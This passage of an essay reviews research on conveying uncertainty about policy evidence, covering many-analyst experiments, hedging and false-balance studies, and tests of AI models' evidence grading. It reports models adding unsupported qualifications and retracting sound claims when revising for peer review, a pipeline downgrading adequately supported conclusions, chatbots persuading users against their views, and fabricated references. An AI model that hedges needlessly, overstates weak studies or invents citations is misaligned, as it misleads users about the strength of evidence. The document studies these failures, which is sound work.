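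Researchers now study both the choice of comparison states and how jobs are counted. Melo, Neumark and colleagues (2026), in *We've Got You Covered*, use evidence from individual establishments, which can in principle separate covered restaurants from exempt ones. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls*, build the comparison in over a thousand ways. Publishing the full range of results makes it much harder to suspect that the analysts picked a convenient one.

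### Two summaries of one literature

Reviewers also choose what to measure, so an assistant can't avoid these arguments by quoting a review. In *Myth or measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2022) collected US studies published since 1992 and identified each one's preferred estimate, in most cases by asking the researchers. Nearly 80 per cent of the estimates were negative, and about half were both negative and statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. They concluded that the literature clearly leans towards job losses. In *Impacts of minimum wages*, a review for the British government, Dube (2019) instead looked at the typical size of the effect, using the *own-wage elasticity*, the percentage change in a group's employment for each 1 per cent that the policy raises its pay. The median was about −0.16, and −0.04 in studies of low-wage workers as a whole, so Dube concluded that the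 effect on jobs was muted.

Both summaries can be true. If the own-wage elasticity were −0.16 everywhere and every study had a standard error of 0.2, about 79 per cent of the estimates would be negative, close to Neumark and Shirley's share, even though the effect was small. But only about 20 per cent would be significantly negative, far fewer than Neumark and Shirley found. Effects probably differ between groups, and journals may also favour significant results, either of which could help explain the difference. Neumark and Shirley found the strongest evidence of losses among teenagers, young adults and less-educated workers, who make up only part of the low-wage workforce.

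An assistant therefore needs to answer separately whether a minimum wage rise causes any job loss and how large the loss is for a given rise. It could say that most US studies find some loss, especially among teenagers, and that the loss is usually small compared with the gain in pay. For a rise that increases pay by 7 per cent, an own-wage elasticity of −0.16 implies a loss of about 1.1 per cent of the affected jobs. Saying that "reviews disagree" would be less helpful, because these two reviews mostly answer different questions.

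### When many teams get the same data

Rival economists may disagree because they know each other's work and have positions to defend. Two experiments removed much of that problem by giving many teams the same question and data at the same time.

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams submitted more than 1,200 estimates. About 25 per cent showed a statistically significant fall in support, 17 per cent a significant rise, and the rest no significant effect. In the teams' written conclusions, about 61 per cent rejected the hypothesis, 26 per cent supported it, and the others thought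 the data couldn't test it.

Breznau and colleagues then recorded every analytical decision they could identify, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use. These decisions left more than 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Expertise and prior beliefs also predicted very little, but the finding about prior beliefs has not held up well. Borjas and Breznau (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* and found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects and teams that opposed it more negative ones. Other participants also gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

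Limited data contributed to this spread. The surveys had many thousands of respondents, but immigration levels varied only across a few dozen countries and a handful of years, so small changes to a model could reverse the result.

Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) used a much larger data set in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*. They asked 146 teams how a US programme that let some immigrants who had arrived as children work legally affected their chance of full-time employment. Each team did the task three times, with fewer choices each time:

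| Round | What the organisers fixed | Spread of the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the data source | 3.1 percentage points |
| 2 | Also the research design | 4.0 points |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 points |

Specifying the research design did not reduce the spread of estimates, largely because many teams did not follow it exactly. The estimates came closer together only when every team received the same cleaned data. Cleaning includes decisions such as whom to count as eligible and how to handle missing answers, which a published paper may mention in one line or leave out. An assistant that reads only abstracts will therefore rarely see the decisions that may have shaped the result.

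### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval usually allows for chance error within one analysis, but not for the different estimate that another careful team might have got from the same records. The first round of the economics experiment gives a rough idea of how much that can matter. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 points, which would imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 points if the estimates followed a bell curve. If a single study of the same question had a standard error of 1 point, its 95 per cent interval would extend about 2 points either side of the estimate. Including the variation between analysts would raise the standard error to √(1² + 2.3²) = 2.5 points, and the interval would extend about 4.9 points either side.

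That correction would be too large if some of the teams simply made mistakes, which a good reviewer would catch. It would be too small if all of them shared a bias that came with the data. No single multiplier will work for every policy, so an assistant should use the spread between actual studies where several exist. For California it could say:

> One team estimates that the $20 minimum wage had reduced fast-food employment by about 3.5 per cent after two years. Other economists using much the same records find almost no loss, mainly because they use a different estimate of how employment would have grown without the law.

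Where only one study exists, the assistant can still say that its margin of error covers chance and not the researchers' choices.

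## What readers take from hedges, grades and two-sided accounts

An assistant can describe the evidence on a law correctly and still leave a reader with the wrong idea of it. Advocates of formal grades expect readers to notice the difference between "probably increases" and "may increase", while advocates of probabilities expect numbers to convey that difference better. People who would withhold a verdict expect readers who see both sides to work out which one the evidence favors. Psychologists have tested versions of all these expectations, though mostly with climate forecasts, official statistics and quiz questions.

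Many of the experiments measure trust, which isn't quite the right measure, since readers should trust a weak finding less. A format works if it leaves readers more confident in well-supported claims than in poorly supported ones, and by roughly the right amount.

### How people read "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases for likelihood. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 13 sentences adapted from an IPCC report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the phrases, some could also look up the IPCC's definitions, and the rest saw a range printed in the sentence.

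| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, number in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, the median reader assigned "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Printing each term's numerical range in the sentence cut the share of interpretations that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53 to 41 per cent. Giving readers access to the definitions helped only slightly, so an assistant shouldn't rely on a link to explain its terms.

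A later survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, says that readers in every sample placed phrases such as "very likely" closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27 per cent of readers understood the phrases as intended. When the numbers were printed alongside, 40 per cent did, so most readers still misread them. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net that some readers' own views of the climate had influenced their answers. People with firm views on guns may well do the same.

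These results favour adding a number, though a number doesn't solve the problem. If an assistant turned RAND's 97 per cent probability that child-access laws reduce firearm deaths into "very likely", many people would take it to mean something nearer 70 per cent. GRADE's standard sentences are harder to assess because GRADE attaches no probability to "probably" or "may", so a reader who takes "probably" to mean 55 per cent hasn't contradicted it.

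Another remedy is to define the phrases the way people already use them. When Budescu and others based new definitions on how American readers ordinarily used the phrases, about 40 per cent of Australian and British readers' interpretations matched them, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's definitions. An assistant could likewise choose its words by what most readers take them to mean.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

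Writers sometimes leave out margins of error for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether mentioning uncertainty lowers trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an official figure, such as the 1,484,000 people unemployed in the UK. One group saw only the figure. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning.

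Across the first four experiments, the verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 with the warning and barely changed with the range. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw a range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

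An assistant therefore risks little by giving a range. A vague warning is riskier, perhaps because "higher or lower" leaves readers to guess by how much. The word "estimated" was too weak, since people who saw it thought the number just as certain as people who didn't.

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. People noticed the range but apparently not how wide it was, and for a policy effect the width is often the main thing a reader needs to know. When the range is wide, the assistant should probably explain what that means, for instance by adding "so the law could have cut or raised crime substantially".

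A range describes statistical error, whereas a grade also covers the quality of the studies. The closest test of a grade is *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), in which 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. People who read that the evidence was of "low" quality trusted it less than people who read nothing about quality, by 0.25 standard deviations, and thought eye protection was less effective, by 0.19 standard deviations.

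That second effect may be reasonable, though it looks like the mistake Guyatt complained of in the dispute over youth gender medicine, where critics treated weak evidence for a treatment as evidence against it. Someone who already doubted that goggles do much should be less persuaded by a poor study than by a good one, just as the sceptic's estimate for shall-issue laws shrank once the calculation allowed for bias. To distinguish reasonable doubt from the mistake, researchers would have to ask people whether eye protection might still be highly effective, since someone who had understood the label would say yes.

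### "May", "suggests" and the past tense

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of writing a conclusion. A *generic* makes a general claim in the present tense without "some" or "most", as in "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The other versions put the claim in the past tense or hedged it with "might" or "the study suggests". The study collected ratings of 18 conclusions in psychology and medicine from 432 people, just over half of whom had graduate degrees, along with 100 sets of ratings from two AI models.

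On five-point scales, readers rated hedged conclusions 0.30 lower than generics for how widely they applied and 0.14 lower for credibility. They rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 lower than generics for how widely they applied, but 0.05 higher for credibility. The differences are small, but using the past tense takes no extra effort. "Shall-issue laws raised violent crime in the 33 states that Donohue's team studied" should sound narrower than "shall-issue laws raise violent crime", and no less believable. It would still need a hedge, since other researchers dispute the finding.

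Readers liked some hedges more than others. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result, 64 per cent of people chose "this study suggests". Only 6 per cent chose the generic wording, which ChatGPT-5 chose most often. Many disliked "might", and one complained that a conclusion with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

GRADE's template allows either "may" or "the evidence suggests" for low-certainty findings. The general preference for "suggests" is a reason to use it, although most respondents in Santesso and colleagues' survey rejected it. Neither survey shows which wording gives readers the right degree of confidence. Peters and colleagues varied the wording of each conclusion but not the strength of the evidence, so when readers found a conclusion less credible, their judgment could have become more or less accurate.

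### Two experts and a headcount

Journalists can create false balance by quoting one expert from each side. A common remedy is *weight-of-evidence* reporting, in which journalists describe the dissent but also say where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. The BBC and the US broadcaster NPR recommend it. The approach depends on readers using that information to decide how much weight to give each quotation.

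*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested that assumption under conditions that favoured it. In three experiments, with about 200 to 300 people each, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a good, mixed or bad review, and estimated the film's overall score. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. The excerpts gave them no reason to change their estimates much, because they already had the full count.

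The excerpts still made people worse at separating the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the excerpts narrowed the average gap between the scores for the two sets of films by only about one point out of 100. In the third, where people had to rate each excerpt before scoring the film, the gap narrowed by nearly five points.

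Koehler then repeated the test with 402 people and the votes of the Chicago panel of economists described earlier. About 90 per cent of the economists supported two of the statements, but they were divided on two others, including one on the minimum wage. People who read a comment from each side saw less agreement among the economists. Where the economists largely agreed, these readers were also less likely to think the agreement was enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about a third less likely to see a consensus.

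Other experiments give more support to weight-of-evidence reporting. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement about the broad expert consensus. This is compatible with Koehler's finding, since Northwestern's researchers helped readers by adding a statement of consensus to a two-sided account, while Koehler found harm from adding two-sided comments to a statement of how the experts divided. Together, the findings suggest that saying where most experts stand corrects only part of the distortion.

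This is a problem for an assistant that withholds its verdict and trusts readers to weigh the arguments. It matters most where the evidence is lopsided, and less on the minimum wage, where a reader who concludes that economists are split is not far wrong. Koehler also tried a milder version, with two excerpts from typical reviews instead of extreme ones. These did not significantly impair people's scoring of the films, though they made the critics seem more united than the count alone did. An assistant quoting economists on a $15 minimum wage might therefore do better to choose someone near the middle than the most extreme economist on each side. Schmalensee, for example, thought employment would probably fall but was unsure that it would fall by much. The assistant would also need to mention that others disagree more sharply.

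### What people infer from an assistant's explanation

Readers also have to judge whether the assistant itself is likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers, with explanations, that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability that it assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see.

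For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about their own reliability.

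Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at judging the answers. This is encouraging for the view that wording should vary with the evidence, because hedging every answer equally would lose that benefit.

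Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A careful answer about a gun law may need an interval, a date, a comparison policy and a note on who disagrees, all of which make it longer. If length alone raises confidence, these additions could make the main claim seem more certain than it would in a short answer. An assistant should probably put the estimate and its main weakness in the first two sentences and offer the rest on request.

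These experiments used models far less capable than the ones people use now, and questions with checkable answers. Matching the wording to a model's internal confidence would help with policy effects only if that confidence reflected the strength of the research.

### Assistants can move opinions on the minimum wage

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, studied what happens when an assistant tries to persuade. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or about college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, from November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The typical chatbot wrote about 750 words. These are the results for the minimum wage, compared with people who had no such conversation:

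| Model | Increase in the share taking the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.7 |

In the first experiment, earlier models arguing against the increase moved opinion by an average of 13.6 points. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of a human campaign advertisement at about 6 points, using results from a previous study.

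These chatbots had instructions to persuade, so an ordinary answer to "does the minimum wage cost jobs?" would presumably change opinions less. The researchers also measured opinions straight after the conversation, and some of the change may have faded later. Even so, the experiment gives some support to the worry about millions of people relying on one adviser. The models persuaded both supporters and opponents of the same increase, so a reader's change of mind is not a sign that the evidence supports the new view.

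Chatbots that hedged more and discussed trade-offs tended to persuade less, while those that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. These are only correlations, and hedging may not be the cause, since a chatbot may hedge more when users push back. If hedging does weaken persuasion, developers who reward convincing answers would train assistants to drop their hedges.

### The missing experiment

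None of these experiments gave people a GRADE-style sentence about a policy in a chat. The climate studies tested probability words, Schneider and colleagues tested a quality label on a health graphic, and Steyvers and colleagues tested expressions of confidence in quiz answers. Anyone forecasting how voters would read "shall-issue laws may increase violent crime" has to combine results from all three.

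A direct test would give people either strong or weak evidence about an invented law, described by a GRADE sentence, a probability with a range, or an account of both sides. Researchers would then ask each reader how likely the law was to have raised crime, and by how much. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, used a similar design with 2,099 German participants and eight versions of a summary about a fictitious tinnitus drug.

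Suppose the strong evidence justified a probability of 90 per cent and the weak evidence 60, a gap of 30 points. If readers of the GRADE sentences answered 70 and 65 on average, the wording would have conveyed only 5 of those points. If readers of the probabilities answered 82 and 63, the numbers would have conveyed 19. The researchers should repeat the test with real gun laws, since people have no loyalties to an invented one.

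Studies of how people interpret hedges should also let participants reply. Someone who reads "may increase" in a chat can ask, "So does it or doesn't it?", and the assistant's answer could easily undo its earlier careful wording.

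## Do assistants report the strength of evidence correctly?

All three views, even the one that withholds a verdict, rely on the assistant to tell strong evidence from weak, and most readers can't check whether it does. Most of the direct tests of this skill use medical research, because medicine has many expert reviews to compare the answers with. These tests have found that models often accept weak studies at face value, but some add needless doubts when asked to grade or check a claim.

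### Reading the same studies as the reviewers

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 24 language models, given the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, reached the reviewers' conclusions. The test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions about how an outcome under one treatment compares with the outcome under another. For each question, the model reads the relevant studies and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

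The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 per cent of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4 per cent. Both models are more than 18 months old and much weaker than the models people use in late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The pattern of errors may persist in newer models. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they often gave a more definite answer. They also matched the reviewers less often when the reviewers had given the evidence a low GRADE rating. Telling the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

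Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scientific scepticism, but one of their results supports this less well than it seems to. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92 per cent of the questions where every study agreed with the review, and on 41 per cent where none did. The researchers decided whether a study "agreed" by asking DeepSeek V3 itself to answer the question from that study alone. A model that gets the right answer from each study separately will tend to get it right from all of them together.

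The models also had less information than the reviewers, with the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and the abstracts of the rest. An abstract often leaves out how many patients dropped out or whether the people measuring the results knew who had received which treatment, and without those details a model can't detect problems with either.

Abstracts may also sound too confident. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles stated their main result. In six of the eight journals, the discussion was more cautious than the abstract. The social science and humanities journals showed no clear difference, so this may be a smaller problem for policy research.

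Somewhat newer models accepted studies just as readily in a harsher test. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 of the MedEvidence questions and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered studies and answered confidently. Telling them to be sceptical helped a little, but each model still answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered studies than for the real ones.

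The models' answers are partly defensible because the question was about what "these studies" showed. Mo and colleagues agree that a model should usually follow the documents it receives. But people often ask an assistant what a study shows when they want to know whether to believe it. Someone who pastes in a badly designed study of a gun law could get a fluent summary with no warning about its design.

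### Stated grades and internal signals

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their explanations did. If the same is true of evidence grades, developers might be able to extract a good grade from a model that states a bad one. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for internal signs of evidence strength in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*.

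The study used 20,611 graded medical claims, most about a sentence long. The researcher ran each claim through a model and recorded the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) at the end of the claim. The researcher then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the grades from the activations, and tested it on 3,093 claims it had not seen. Separately, the researcher asked the model to rate the evidence for each claim as high, moderate, low or very low.

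For the typical model, the classifier was right 47 per cent of the time and the model's stated grade was right 22 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Six of the 22 models gave no usable grades when asked without examples.

These figures make the classifier look better than it was. Because 49 per cent of the test claims were graded "low", a program that always answered "low" would have been right that often. On a fairer measure, the classifier could tell a claim with a given grade from a claim without it about 72 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so the activations contained some information about the grade.

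Most of that information came from vocabulary. A program that counted words and letter sequences scored 79 per cent on the same measure, and adding the activations lowered its score slightly. If the better trials in the collection were more likely to study deaths and the worse ones to study blood tests, for example, a classifier could guess many grades from the word "mortality" without any information about how the researchers ran the trials. Such a shortcut should fail on claims from a different source, and the classifier's score did fall to 52 per cent when it was trained on two grading systems and tested on another.

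The models' inaccurate stated grades are also weaker evidence against them than they seem. The models saw only the claim, and nobody can tell from "the drug reduced pain" whether the trial was sound. In addition, 19,870 of the grades they were marked against came from an automated risk-of-bias score, which the study divided into bands called moderate, low and very low. GRADE starts randomised trials at "high", so a model that applied that rule to these trials would have been wrong every time.

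An assistant should look up a published grade or read the studies rather than grade a finding from a one-sentence description. This probably applies to closed models too, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, though Tayebi Arasteh did not test them.

### A grading procedure that was too strict

In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) found the opposite error. They collected 16 sets of AI research papers and had people check 96 conclusions drawn from them. The people rated the support as moderate for 61 conclusions and weak for 35. The researchers then ran a grading pipeline in which a language model extracted information from the papers and fixed rules turned it into a label, which could also be "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence".

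Of the 61 conclusions that humans had labelled moderate, the pipeline rated only two as moderate. It rated 22 as weak, 16 as uncertain and 21 as insufficient evidence. Overall, it matched the human label 3 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "moderate" would have matched it 64 per cent of the time.

One cause was that the rules lowered the label on conclusions for lacking evidence they didn't need. The human raters accepted a conclusion as moderate if the papers directly supported it and it didn't go beyond what the papers had measured. The rules lowered the label if, for instance, nobody had tested the result in real use. A reviewer would make the same mistake by downgrading the claim "violent crime rose in these 33 states" because no studies covered other countries.

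The researchers also had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash label the same conclusions without the pipeline. They scored the labels from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the moderate and weak conclusions.

| How the label was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model chooses "moderate" or "weak" | 0.530 |
| The model can also choose "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence" | 0.223 |
| The same four labels, plus notes on gaps in the evidence | 0.219 |
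| The full pipeline | 0.041 |

Offering two more labels accounted for 63 per cent of the 0.489 fall in the score from the first row to the last. The notes on gaps accounted for about 1 per cent and the pipeline's rules for the other 36 per cent. These are shares of the fall in the score, so they don't show that the extra labels caused 63 per cent of the 59 downgrades.

The fall also doesn't prove that the models misjudged the evidence. The human raters could choose only "moderate" or "weak", so the scoring counted every "uncertain" as an error, even when the support was thin and "uncertain" meant much the same as "weak". When Fu and colleagues counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score across all 96 conclusions rose from 0.270 to 0.647, higher than the 0.555 it achieved with only two labels to choose from. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash came close to their two-label scores but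 did not exceed them.

The pipeline would still be too cautious even if its extra labels were counted as "weak." It would then be right about all 35 weak conclusions but wrong about 59 of the 61 moderate ones.

This was a small pilot on AI papers, but it is a useful warning that an assistant's grades can be fairly compared with a reviewer's only if both use the same scale. Marking an assistant's GRADE ratings against RAND's labels would therefore be unfair.

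### Doubts that appear on request

A newer study, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found needless caution in some of the latest models. The researchers asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" something, and recorded how often a model retracted a claim made in the original.

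| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analysing results | Authors' claims retracted, in all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 1.0% |

The wording of the request strongly affected how many qualifications the models added. When the researchers asked only for polishing, no model added more qualifications than the authors had used. When they asked GPT-6-astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning review, it added about 80 per cent as many as it did when the request mentioned peer review. A request to address a reviewer's likely concerns prompted the most qualifications.

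Some of this caution was warranted. Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers, concentrating on claims it seemed to have retracted. They agreed that 28 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The students also checked 60 added qualifications, mostly from GPT-6-astra, which were less often warranted. They agreed that 16 were warranted, 36 added nothing for a careful reader, and three were wrong.

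The researchers did not test answers to policy questions. If assistants behave the same way on those questions, they might describe the evidence on a gun law as weaker to someone who asks "Are you sure?" than to someone who only asks about the law. The evidence would be the same in both conversations, so the weaker description would be miscalibrated unless the assistant had found a real mistake in its first answer.

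Automated grading could make redundant hedging worse. Two AI reviewers scored the rewritten paragraphs an average of 0.82 points lower out of 10 when the researchers removed only the qualifications. The shorter text may explain part of the drop. Four human readers, however, found GPT-6-astra's more heavily qualified versions harder to read. Training an assistant on such AI scores would reward redundant hedges, though training it to be persuasive might remove useful ones.

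### Measuring whether an answer admits disagreement

An assistant that describes a dispute has to notice when its sources conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to measure this. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and labels each source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that have sources on both sides. The other is the average, over all the claims, of

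contradicting sources ÷ (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

Lower is better on both scores. Suppose an answer about shall-issue laws makes three claims and draws on four sources:

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws raise violent crime | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The effect grows over ten years | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Many states adopted the laws after 1980 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

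Two of the three claims are in conflict, so the first score is 0.67. The second is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.25. If the answer instead said "most studies find that the laws raise violent crime, but some do not", that claim would no longer be in conflict, because all four sources would support at least part of it and the method counts partial support as support.

The researchers then asked three models to write reports on 100 disputed topics from conflicting web pages. They used a plain request, a request to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a longer set of rules about attributing claims and noting conflicts. This is the share of claims in conflict:

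| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance therefore changed very little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may partly explain this. A report such as "Donohue found a rise. Moody and Marvell found no significant effect" is balanced, but the method may split it into two claims, each of which a source contradicts.

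On a separate test of common misconceptions, specific feedback improved accuracy more than a general instruction to consider the evidence. The researchers told four models which of their claims conflicted and asked them to answer again, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. An assistant could run a similar check on a draft answer before showing it to the user.

A good ConflictScore can't show that an answer is fair, because the method counts every source equally. A conspiracy website counts as much as a systematic review, and ten papers that reanalyse the same crime data count as ten sources. If 19 sound studies found that a law raised crime and one poor study disagreed, an assistant could give a falsely balanced summary, such as "some studies find a rise and others do not", without any penalty.

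An assistant also has to cite real research, because readers can't judge a disagreement if one side's main study doesn't exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18 and 50 per cent of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, and between 10 and 58 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions.

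### False balance in health answers

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of five chatbots published in the journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Researchers asked each chatbot (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They scored the answers for accuracy and completeness, and paid particular attention to false balance, which is giving unscientific claims equal standing with scientific ones.

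CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that researchers judged 49.6 per cent of the chatbots' answers problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic. The chatbots usually sounded confident and gave few caveats. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

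These figures do not measure how often today's assistants give false balance. The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025, almost two years ago, with questions designed to push them towards misinformation. The overall rating also combined false balance with other faults, such as inaccuracy. Newer assistants may do better on ordinary questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury, none of them from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. That test measured accuracy, which is easier to achieve than a fair account of a dispute.

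### From medicine to policy

Assistants probably make both errors on policy questions too, but we can't tell from the medical tests how often. Accepting weak studies may be a bigger problem in policy research because the flaws are harder to see. A reader can often tell from an abstract that a drug trial had only 40 patients, but not that a gun study used two different adoption dates for Alabama or that its result depended on one year of murders in North Dakota.

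On the other hand, famous policy disputes come with published criticism. An assistant that finds Bondy and colleagues' paper can read about the problem with the North Dakota data instead of having to discover it. It could therefore do well on concealed-carry laws and badly on an obscure licensing rule that only one team has studied.

Answers about policy are also harder to mark, because competent reviewers may rate the same research differently. In medicine, a Cochrane review gives each question a reference answer. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) scores AI agents on clinical evidence synthesis against a rubric. A policy version would need at least two independent teams to rate each set of studies on the same scale, and should leave out questions on which they disagree widely.

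None of the tests above checks whether a current assistant, answering an ordinary question about a policy, changes its confidence by the right amount when the evidence changes. Researchers could test this by giving assistants Moody and Lott's paper, which reports that concealed-carry laws reduce murder, and asking how strong the evidence is. They could then show some assistants the criticism that the result for shall-issue laws is no longer statistically significant when two observations are removed, which should make them much less confident. Others would see only the correction of the misprinted estimate for permitless carry, which should change the number they quote but have little effect on their confidence in the shall-issue result. An assistant would fail the test if it ignored the criticism or lost the same amount of confidence whichever one it saw.

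An assistant may already know about a policy dispute from its training, so researchers should test it mostly on studies newer than the model. They should include findings that suit each political side, in case its errors favor one side, and report overstatement and understatement separately. Two assistants that each describe 60 of 100 findings correctly have the same accuracy, but they need different corrections if one overstates the remaining 40 and the other overstates 20 and understates 20.

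## Do assistants' errors lean politically or follow the user?

Suppose an assistant reports the results of 200 policy studies, half favouring government intervention and half favouring leaving things to the market. It gets 140 right and reverses the other 60. If it is right about 70 of each hundred, its errors cancel out, and it reports 100 results for each side. Users then have reason to be cautious about any single answer. But if it is right about 80 of the pro-government results and 60 of the pro-market ones, its overall accuracy is the same, yet it reports 120 results for intervention and only 80 for the market. A regular user would come to think that the research favours intervention by three to two, when it is evenly split.

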